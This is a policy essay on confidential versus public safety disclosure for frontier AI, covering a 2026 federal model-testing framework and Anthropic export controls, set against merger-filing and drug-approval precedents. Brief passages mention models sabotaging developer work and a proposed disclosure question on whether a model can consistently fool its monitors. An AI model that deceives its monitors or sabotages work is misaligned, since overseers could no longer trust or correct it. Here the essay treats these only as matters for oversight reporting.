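The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Government testers could therefore receive written information as well as access to the models. The Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

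A separate clause of the order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities in software generally and the distribution of patches. Participation is voluntary, so this is information sharing rather than incident reporting.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause applies only to section 3. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

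### Export controls on Anthropic and the release of GPT-5.6

On Friday 12 June the department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as DW noted. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Operators of online services do not normally know their users' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need controls to determine it.

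The department withdrew the controls about three weeks later. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials had first worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. Anthropic announced both the controls and their withdrawal, so the evidence for them does not depend on anonymous sources.

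OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, came out while those controls were in force. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch on 26 June. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company said it was "starting with a limited preview" at the government's request. Only a small group of trusted partners got the model at first, and OpenAI told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release, and GPT-5.6 became generally available the next day.

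The staged launch resembled the process the executive order describes, with government access first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. But the framework did not yet exist, so OpenAI and the officials worked without its rules on confidentiality or timing. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, and disclosed this on 21 July.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. In its view, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could not safely refuse. The timing supports that reading, but OpenAI's statement shows only that the government made a request, not what officials would have done if the company had refused. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Congressional Research Service is more reserved, but suggests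 that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

The episode could make developers either more or less candid with the government, even if no official made a threat. A company that gives the government early evidence of a model's hacking ability now knows that the government can take the model off the market within a day. It also knows that cooperation can help to get a model released, as it seems to have done for Anthropic.

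### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials reviewed the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Almost everything known about its contents comes from people whom reporters do not name. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop*, which draws on several sources briefed on the meetings. They describe these terms:

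- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who has access.
- "Employees" have limited access to the models during the review.
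- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.

If this account is right, the framework departs from the order. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The framework also excludes open models, which the order does not. The exclusion makes some practical sense because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, but that is also a reason to examine the model before release, when the developer can still change or withhold it.

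The rule on employees is ambiguous. Nolan takes it to mean that the developer's own staff would have limited use of the model while the government examined it, which would be a significant restriction. The rule might instead apply to government employees. This reading fits the order better, because the order lists insider risk among the protections that apply when a developer gives the government access.

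Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible, according to people familiar with the discussions. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what the public will receive, but the government may then see the model only after the developer's staff have used it for months. In that case, California's summaries of internal-use risk could provide an earlier warning than the federal tests.

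### What the government has kept from the public

The White House chose not to publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmark and not the framework. Axios quoted an unnamed White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies outside the August meetings did not know the terms, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked for the text in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

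Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies to obtain the documents, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter. Exemption 4 would be a weak ground for withholding the whole framework, because the government wrote it. The exemption should cover at most any passages that reveal what developers had told officials in confidence.

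The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown about it in *The Many Open Questions*. One question was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company that joined might have to delay or refuse access for UK AISI, which publishes results that American officials might prefer to keep secret.

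The administration later announced an accord with industry on 29 September (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear whether either step changed the framework's terms or the list of officials who can see a developer's model.

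CAISI has also become less open. In early June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to unnamed people whose account Hsiao (2026) relays in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI's web page nevertheless lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or CAISI may not have followed it fully. By 8 November, however, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

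The same story reported that CAISI had no permanent leader, although it had appointed a director, Chris Fall, by May. The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), again citing unnamed sources, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If those sources are right, a developer that agreed to let a technical body in the Commerce Department test its model may not know which political officials hear the results.

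## The case for a closed filing under oath, and how merger notification works

Voluntary testing shows officials only the models that a developer chooses to submit. State laws require reports, but those on internal use are only summaries. Officials could learn more from a closed filing under oath. Developers would have to give a specialist agency their full evidence early, and a senior executive would swear that it was complete. The law would forbid the agency to release it.

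The argument for a closed filing is that developers can tell officials more if the public won't see it. If a developer has to publish its safety tests, its lawyers and press officers will edit them first. If it knew that no rival, attacker or journalist would see the raw results, it could give them to officials, including the prompts that defeated its safeguards. Confidentiality also allows developers to report earlier. Officials can do most about a model before its release, which is also when developers have the most reason to hide its existence from competitors.

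A closed filing works only if the law requires the agency to keep it secret. Under FOIA's Exemption 4, officials can choose not to protect a company's secrets, so a cautious company will leave out anything it can't risk having released. A specialist agency helps because its staff can understand a technical report without sharing it with other departments. The oath makes up for the loss of public scrutiny by making an executive personally answerable for the filing.

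### Two proposals for AI

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort a developer's information by who may read it, which they call differential disclosure. Only government bodies would learn how the company builds its models, including its training data, computing resources and any training runs under way. Evidence about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that file their own reports. A report on a dangerous incident would describe what happened but leave out the model's architecture and training methods. The developer could also limit what it told each part of government, for example by sending evidence about biological weapons only to agencies that work on biosecurity.

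The line between the two kinds of information is hard to draw, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A technique for aligning a model is a safeguard, but it may also make the product better. Another difficulty is that, in their own examples, other developers and outside experts could read complete reports on break-ins and leaked model weights. Those reports would also be useful to an attacker, and a fully closed filing would keep them inside the agency.

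Kolt and colleagues want the receiving agency to be independent and to have good information security, technical skill, and the authority and resources to respond. Their scheme could start out voluntary. If governments made it compulsory, Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, apply a similar split to models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require reports on internal use but don't specify their contents in this detail. The proposed questions include:

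- how long the models work without human direction
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether staff have tested if the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it
- what share of the computing for internal use goes to these models.

The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details. For example, a sudden rise in the share of computing power a company uses internally could show officials that AI is taking over its research, but publishing that figure could reveal the company's strategy and push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies would still have some reason to stay silent even if their reports were secret, because the regulator may dislike what it reads.

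Anthropic's work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a precedent. When METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, Anthropic answered METR's questions and gave it "pre-existing internal materials". Such documents are often better evidence than a report written for a regulator, because staff wrote them to help the company make its own decisions and they show what it knew at the time. Anthropic shared them voluntarily, but American merger law has required companies to hand over such documents since 1978.

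### Why Congress wanted notice of mergers

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but for decades companies did not have to tell the government about a merger in advance. Some closed their deals quickly and quietly, in what critics called "midnight mergers", before officials could go to court.

By then it was often too late, because once two companies have combined their assets and management, it is hard to turn one of them back into an independent competitor. Supporters of a notification law compared undoing a finished merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). A 1976 House report, quoted in the Chamber of Commerce's *Amended Complaint* (2025), used the same image. Customers may also pay higher prices for as long as the lawsuit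 lasts. The government's case against El Paso Natural Gas, which had bought a competing pipeline company in 1957, took 17 years.

Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR Act). It makes companies report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait while officials decide whether to challenge them under the Clayton Act. The HSR Act itself does not prohibit any merger.

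### One deal from start to finish

Suppose Alder, a fictional maker of dental scanners with annual sales of $2 billion, agrees on 1 June 2026 to buy a smaller rival, Birch, for $400 million.

Alder's lawyers first check the size thresholds, which the FTC adjusts each year for economic growth. In 2026 the main threshold is $133.9 million. For deals worth up to $535.5 million, a filing is required only if the companies themselves are also large enough, and Alder and Birch are. The lawyers can establish all this from the price and the two companies' accounts, without judging whether the deal would harm competition.

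Each company then completes a form. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) describes the original 1978 version, which requires the company to state who owns it, what it is buying or selling, how much it earns from each product, where its business overlaps with the other party's, and, if it is the buyer, what else it has recently acquired in the same industry.

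The companies must also attach certain existing documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), a complaint about missing documents, quotes the instructions. Item 4(c) covers "all studies, surveys, analyses, and reports" that officers or directors wrote or received to evaluate the deal's effect on matters such as market shares, competitors and potential sales growth. Item 4(d) adds material from investment bankers and estimates of the savings from combining the companies. If Alder's head of sales gave the board a presentation predicting that prices could rise by 8% once Birch stopped undercutting them, Alder must attach it. A company that leaves something out must explain why.

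An executive from Alder and one from Birch must each certify, under penalty of perjury, that their company's filing is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of their knowledge, and that they supervised its preparation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the signature also stops the company from later denying that the information was complete and accurate.

Both companies file on 10 June, which starts a 30-day waiting period. Officials assign the case to the FTC. If the FTC took no action, Alder could buy Birch after 10 July. The companies could also ask the FTC to end the wait early. But FTC staff read the presentation about prices, and on 8 July they issue a "second request", a much broader demand for documents and data. The companies take until 9 November to comply, which starts another 30-day wait, ending on 9 December. By then the FTC must negotiate changes to the deal,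 ask a federal court to block it, or let it proceed, unless the companies agree to more time. If the FTC lets the deal proceed, it can still challenge the merger later.

Suppose Alder had left out the presentation. Its filing would have been incomplete, so the waiting period would never have started. If Alder had bought Birch anyway, it would have broken the law every day until it corrected the filing. The maximum penalty is $53,088 a day, so a year's delay could cost it about $19.4 million, even if the merger itself was lawful.

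Companies reported 260 deals in November 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas cites agency figures showing that officials investigate about 8% of reported deals and issue second requests for about 3%. The short form lets officials screen many deals to find the few that deserve months of work.

### What the secrecy clause protects

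The HSR Act's secrecy clause, 15 U.S.C. 18a(h), exempts from FOIA everything that companies file under the Act, including their answers to a second request. It also provides that no such material "may be made public", which removes the discretion that Exemption 4 leaves to officials.

The clause has two exceptions. Officials may disclose material relevant to an administrative or judicial proceeding, so if the FTC sued to block Alder's purchase, it could use the presentation about prices in its case. The Act also allows disclosure to Congress or its authorised committees, and sets no rules for what they may do with the material. A company that files can therefore be confident that a journalist's request will fail, but its documents may still become public in other ways.

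The companies can also give up some secrecy by asking the agencies to end the waiting period early. If the agencies agree, they must publish a notice identifying the deal.

### How state officials lost access to the filings

State attorneys general can also sue to stop mergers, and in the 1980s several asked the FTC for companies' merger filings. They argued that giving a document to another law enforcement office in confidence did not make it public. In 1985, two federal appeals courts held that the secrecy clause barred the FTC from sharing the filings with the states (the Fifth Circuit in *Mattox v. FTC* and the Second Circuit in *Lieberman v. FTC*). After that, a state that wanted the filings usually had to ask the companies to waive confidentiality or demand the documents under its own law.

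In 2025, Washington and Colorado adopted versions of a model law from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for the states. A company that makes a federal merger filing must send a copy to the state's attorney general if it has its main office in the state, or if it makes enough sales there of the goods or services involved in the deal. The laws add no waiting period. The attorney general must keep the filing confidential but may share it with states that have similar laws. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

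A federal AI law that copied the HSR Act's secrecy clause would probably create the same problem. Federal officials could not send a developer's filing to the state agencies that receive incident reports in California, New York and Illinois, even if it described a danger to people there. Congress could write an exception for those agencies, or the states could demand their own copies, but each additional copy would give attackers another opportunity to steal the information.

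### Penalties for missing and altered documents

The government has long punished companies for leaving out Item 4 documents. In 1999 an investment fund run by Blackstone paid $2.785 million for omitting one, and the partner who had certified the filing paid $50,000. Hearst paid $4 million in 2001 over documents missing from its filing on the purchase of Medi-Span, a competing supplier of drug information. In a separate case over the merger, Hearst later gave up $19 million in profits and agreed to sell Medi-Span. Iconix, a clothing brand company, paid $550,000 in 2007 for leaving documents out of its filing.

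The case against KKR, a private equity firm, was much larger. The U.S. Department of Justice sued it in January 2025 over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. It alleged that KKR had omitted documents from its filings for at least ten deals, altered documents for at least eight, and made no filing for two. Some filings had both omissions and alterations.

One of the deals was KKR's purchase of Emsi, which analysed job-market data, for about $350 million. KKR already owned Emsi's main competitor, Burning Glass. According to the complaint, KKR attached two documents to its filing and left out 28, including some that described the market as having only two players. A partner marked the "Competitive Behavior" section of a chart for revision "for HSR purposes", and an employee deleted that row before KKR filed the document. After the merger, a consultant recommended raising prices by an average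 of about 20%, partly because there was less competition. In another deal, KKR allegedly removed 40 of a document's 48 pages.

The complaint also describes how an omission came to light. When KKR tried to buy TalentNeuron for $300 million in 2022, its filing included only two Item 4 documents. The Antitrust Division noticed how few there were and opened an investigation. KKR withdrew the filing and resubmitted it with two more documents, one of them a report to its investment committee. The executive who certified the first filing sat on that committee and had seen the report presented immediately before signing. A subpoena later produced three more documents, and KKR abandoned the deal.

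The Justice Department originally sought more than $650 million from KKR but announced a $250 million settlement on 26 August 2026. An official quoted in Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) called the amount "more than 20 times any prior HSR penalty". A federal judge approved the agreement two days later, according to Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay 250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026). The agreement covers all of KKR's deals filed before 2025 (Claims Journal, 2026). KKR disputes the department's account and did not admit wrongdoing, according to MLex's *KKR to pay record $250M fine to US DOJ* (2026). Because the case settled, no court has tested the evidence at trial.

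If the allegations are right, KKR's filings were dishonest even though they were confidential and made under oath. The officials who caught the TalentNeuron omission knew roughly how many documents a deal of that size should produce, and they had the power to demand more. In the Emsi deal, the government received the missing documents almost two years after the merger. A new AI agency would have few earlier filings for comparison, so it would find it harder to recognise a filing with suspiciously few documents, and it would need subpoena powers from the start.

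### The expanded form and the courts

The FTC tried to get more information from the first filing. In 2023 it proposed 34 new categories of material for the form, and in October 2024 it adopted about 20 of them. The new form, which took effect in February 2025, required companies to explain their reasons for the deal, describe overlapping products and supply relationships, and hand over more documents.

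A year later the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck it down in a case brought by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. The HSR Act lets the FTC demand only what is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may break antitrust law. The court read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The government itself had estimated that the average time to prepare a filing would rise from 37 hours to 105, at an extra cost of $39,644 per filing and about $139 million a year.

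The court called the claimed benefits "illusory or, at least, unsubstantiated". The FTC's lawyer could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The agency cited a study of hospital mergers that had raised prices after passing review. But the old form had been enough to prompt second requests for those mergers, and officials had failed to stop the mergers for other reasons. The court also objected that every company would bear the cost, including the 92% whose deals officials never investigate.

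The FTC appealed, but in May the Fifth Circuit paused the case until 31 December 2026. Meanwhile, the old form remains in use. The agencies told the court they expected to propose a new version by the end of the year, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). A group of state attorneys general wants the expanded form back, as Haynes Boone's *HSR update status quo while agencies consider new premerger rules* reports.

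An AI agency that had to justify its form in the same way would have an advantage, because far fewer companies would file. If ten developers each filed four times a year, at the same extra cost per filing, they would together pay about $1.6 million a year. But the agency would struggle to show that new questions would catch something the old ones had missed, because much of the harm it was looking for would not have happened yet. Congress could make this easier by listing the required documents in the law itself. It did something similar for mergers in 2022, when it required companies to report certain foreign subsidies.

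### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The waiting period for a merger falls between the signing of the agreement and the closing of the deal. Building a model is more continuous. A developer trains it, adjusts it, uses it in-house, shows it to a few customers, releases it and then keeps changing it. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a report should be due at a fixed time before or after release, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. A waiting period would also be less effective for AI. Merging companies must remain separate while officials read their filings, but a developer waiting to release a model may already be using it to build the next one.

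Even merger law is hard to apply to deals that lack a clear purchase. In a "reverse acquihire", one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft made such a deal with the AI developer Inflection in 2024. In March 2026 the agencies asked for comments on whether the form and rules should cover these arrangements. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* (2026) warns that such arrangements are hard to define without covering a large volume of ordinary business. An AI law that required a filing for each "new model" would face a similar problem, because a developer could call its next model an update.

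A merger also involves a second company. Birch files its own form and documents, which may reveal something that Alder left out. After KKR bought Emsi, investigators could demand evidence from Emsi's former owner as well as from KKR. A developer training a model has no counterparty. A cloud provider may know how much computing the developer used, and an outside evaluator may know some test results, but neither is likely to have seen the developer's internal debate about risk.

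Companies announce many large mergers before they close, so customers and competitors can complain to the agencies even though the filings are secret. When a company uses a model only in-house, the public may not know there is anything to complain about. The agency would then hear only the developer's side, unless an employee came forward.

A filing's usefulness also depends on the agency's power to act on it. An FTC lawyer who reads an alarming merger document can ask a court to block the deal, because the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that harm competition. No federal law sets an equivalent safety standard for AI models. An agency that received an alarming report could try to persuade the developer to wait, or another department could use a power meant for a different purpose, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Anthropic.

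The duty to hand over existing documents would be easier to apply to AI, because it does not depend on a single event or a counterparty. A law could require developers to attach to each periodic filing every risk assessment that had reached the board or the executives who approved a model's use. Documents about a merger usually exist, because a board needs an analysis before it spends $400 million on a rival. But a company can more easily skip a safety test, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A law that required AI developers to hand over documents would therefore also need to require them to carry out the tests.

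## The case for publishing after review, and how drug approval works

When a filing is confidential, the public has to trust the agency to notice what the company left out and to act on what it reads. A second view is that companies may file in confidence while they develop a product, but outsiders should be able to read the safety evidence once the product reaches the public. Only a few kinds of information, such as how to make the product, would stay confidential.

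Supporters of publishing after review give two reasons. First, regulators miss things because a small staff reads each file under a deadline. Outside researchers can return to the file years later and compare it with files on similar products. Second, companies report selectively, often without lying. If a company runs two trials and publishes only the successful one, readers can't tell that the other exists. To find the omission, someone has to compare what the company told the regulator with what it told the public.

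Researchers have compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on medicines with the public record. The FDA receives far more evidence about a drug than doctors have usually been able to read, and its files show how misleading the public record became.

### The argument applied to AI

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which developers would publish information about their models and independent evaluators would check it.

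Two of the report's historical cases concern companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues see a similar gap in AI, because developers know the most about what their models can do. The cases are good evidence that companies hide risks, but weaker evidence for publication. Neither industry was filing its research confidentially with a capable regulator, so the cases can't show whether that would have been enough.

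*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined four state bills, from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Each would have let developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they had to publish, even when the public needed the information to judge a danger. For example, if a developer invented an efficient safety test that a rival could copy once it knew the basic idea, the developer could lawfully redact the whole description of the test. It could also redact material that only arguably qualified as a trade secret, because the bills included no procedure for contesting a redaction.

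Hattingh proposes two changes. Developers could no longer cite trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, although they could still cite public safety or national security. They would also submit their redactions to the state attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work similarly and also let members of the public petition for a challenge. California enacted SB 53 without either change two weeks after Hattingh's article appeared.

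Delay could make such changes harder. Hattingh warns that laws that always put trade secrecy ahead of disclosure will lead developers to expect secrecy, which would strengthen their takings claims if a state later required them to disclose more.

### What a drug company files in confidence

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application describes the animal studies, the manufacturing process and the trial protocol. The protocol states in advance whom the company will enrol, what doses they will get and which outcome will count as success. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

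The FDA won't even disclose that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless someone has already made that public, under section 312.130 of its rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND*. But the FDA estimates that companies or third parties already disclose about 96% of filings for novel drugs, according to Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*.

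During the trial, the company must report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. It has 15 days after deciding that the reaction qualifies, or seven days after first hearing of it if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The rules make one exception to secrecy here, which lets a person who took the experimental drug ask the FDA for any safety report about their own case. SB 53 gives no such right to someone harmed in an AI incident.

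When the trials are finished, the company applies for approval. The application generally includes tables of individual patients' data and case report forms, the records that doctors fill in for each participant (eCFR, *Content and format of an NDA*). FDA statisticians can therefore rerun the company's analysis instead of relying on its summary. Inspectors also visit trial sites and compare the submitted data with patients' medical records. A frontier developer's summary of internal-use risk does not give California officials comparable data to check.

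### What approval opens to the public

The FDA's main rule on secrecy, section 314.430 in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), opens the file in stages:

| Stage | What the FDA may release | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | A summary of selected safety and effectiveness data, if the company's application is already public knowledge and the public needs the summary to consider a pending issue | Everything else |
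| On approval | Summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, most trial protocols, reports of adverse reactions without names, and correspondence with the company | Full trial data, manufacturing methods, formulas, and production and sales figures |
| When the FDA could approve a generic copy, or when the application has finally failed | Full safety and effectiveness data, on request | Manufacturing methods, formulas, and production and sales figures |

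Once a drug is approved, the public can thus see the FDA's account of the evidence but not the company's full reports. Since 2007 the agency has also had to post its reviews of drugs with new active ingredients within 30 days of approval, even if no one requests them.

The FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* explains why the agency withholds the full data until generic competition is possible. Under a 1984 law, the data become available as soon as the agency could approve a generic version. By then a rival can rely on the original company's trials to get its own copy approved, so secrecy no longer protects the company much. The company can still try to show "extraordinary circumstances", but otherwise the rule sets the time of release in advance, so officials don't have to weigh the harm to the company each time a journalist asks for the data.

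Once the FDA has approved a drug, anyone can read reports of its suspected side effects, with the names removed. California, by contrast, exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, even when the model has millions of users.

### Penalties for false data

In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that several makers of generic drugs had bribed FDA employees or submitted false data. One company, Vitarine, had passed off the brand-name drug as its own product in tests meant to show that the two were equivalent.

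The FDA responded in 1991 with a policy that lets it stop reviewing a company's applications when it finds a pattern of false data, until the company proves that the rest of its data can be trusted. A year later Congress passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act. It bars people convicted of felonies connected with drug approval from working for drug companies, and can bar a company from seeking approval for generic drugs for up to ten years. Civil fines can reach $250,000 for an individual and $1 million for a company.

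The fines are small for a large drug maker, but a halt in reviews can keep its new products off the market for years. KKR, in contrast, could settle its merger-filing case with money. An AI agency without power over releases would also have to rely on fines, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would matter little to a company earning billions.

### What doctors did not see

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, used the agency's files to measure what doctors who relied on journals had missed. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) covered 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, that companies had registered with the FDA for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For each trial, the researchers read the FDA's review, searched the journals for a matching article, and compared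 their conclusions about the main outcome.

The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared as though they had succeeded, and three appeared with a result that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, but the success rate in the FDA's files was 51%. The articles also overstated the drugs' average advantage over placebo by about a third, reporting 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

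When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, each of the 12 drugs did better than placebo, so these numbers don't show that the agency approved useless drugs. The researchers also couldn't tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

The study offers some support for confidential filing, since companies had told the regulator about trials that failed. The duty to file, the raw data and the threat of inspection may explain this disclosure better than secrecy does. But the FDA's more accurate picture did not reach doctors choosing treatments. Turner and colleagues could correct the published record only because the FDA releases its reviews after approval, and they did so two decades after the first of these drugs went on sale.

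Secrecy also hid harm to patients. In the 1990s the company that is now GSK tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. The 275 participants took paroxetine, an older drug or a placebo. Depression scores fell by about 11 points with paroxetine and 9 with placebo, a difference that chance could explain. An internal memo from 1998 advised that stating that the drug had not been shown to work would be "commercially unacceptable". In 2001 a journal article presented paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated.

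The FDA saw the data in 2002 and agreed that the trial had failed, but accepted that the drug's label need not mention it. Doctors who relied on the article had no way to know what the agency had concluded. In 2003, British and American officials warned against giving the drug to under-18s, after a further analysis by the company pointed to a risk of suicidal behaviour. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) later reanalysed the company's records. It confirmed that paroxetine had not beaten placebo, and found an increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, some of which the original article had listed as "emotional lability".

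New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over its handling of this and other paediatric trials. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

### Trial registers and the European files

In 2007, Congress applied a similar duty to companies generally. They must register most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and name the main outcome they will measure. They must post results within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome, but can delay if they are still seeking approval for the drug. Because trials are registered before anyone knows whether they will succeed, outsiders can see that results are missing if a company withholds a failure.

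Enforcement was weak. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in the *Lancet*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of them, and for 41% on time. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any. Reporting nevertheless seems to have improved. When Turner and other researchers repeated the antidepressant study in 2022 with four newer drugs, they found that journals had accurately reported just under half of the unsuccessful trials, up from 3 of 36 in the original study. The new sample was small, and other things besides registration had changed.

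The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, went further. Under Policy 0070, which it began applying to new applications in 2015, it publishes the clinical study reports behind its decisions. These reports describe a trial's methods and results in full and can run to thousands of pages. The company proposes redactions and the EMA decides whether to accept them. The agency has to keep the files secure until it publishes them, but in 2020 hackers stole some of them.

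The EMA's first-year figures suggest that companies claim more secrecy than they need. The agency accepted about a quarter of the redactions that companies requested on commercial grounds, and only about one published page in 10,000 contained such a redaction. SB 53 lets developers decide on their own redactions without this check. Reviewing and publishing documents takes staff, though. The EMA suspended publication in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in 2023.

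The drug company PTC Therapeutics and the animal-health company Intervet also went to court to stop the EMA from releasing their reports to people who had requested them. They wanted courts to presume that such reports were confidential as a whole. The EU Court of Justice refused on 22 January 2020. It held that a company must identify the passages it wants to withhold and explain how releasing them would harm it, and that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. Seven months earlier, the US Supreme Court had made it easier for companies to keep information confidential, ruling in *Argus Leader* that they need not prove substantial competitive harm.

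### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades it usually left the company to tell the public what the letter contained. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the releases covered only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for declining approval, or about 14%. When the agency had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, companies didn't disclose the request about 40% of the time, according to the FDA.

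In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 letters, all about drugs it had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most were already public. The larger change came that September, when the agency posted 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to release new letters promptly. Wicks and Butler (2025) found in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the FDA had left most criticism of the clinical evidence readable and blacked out most criticism of manufacturing.

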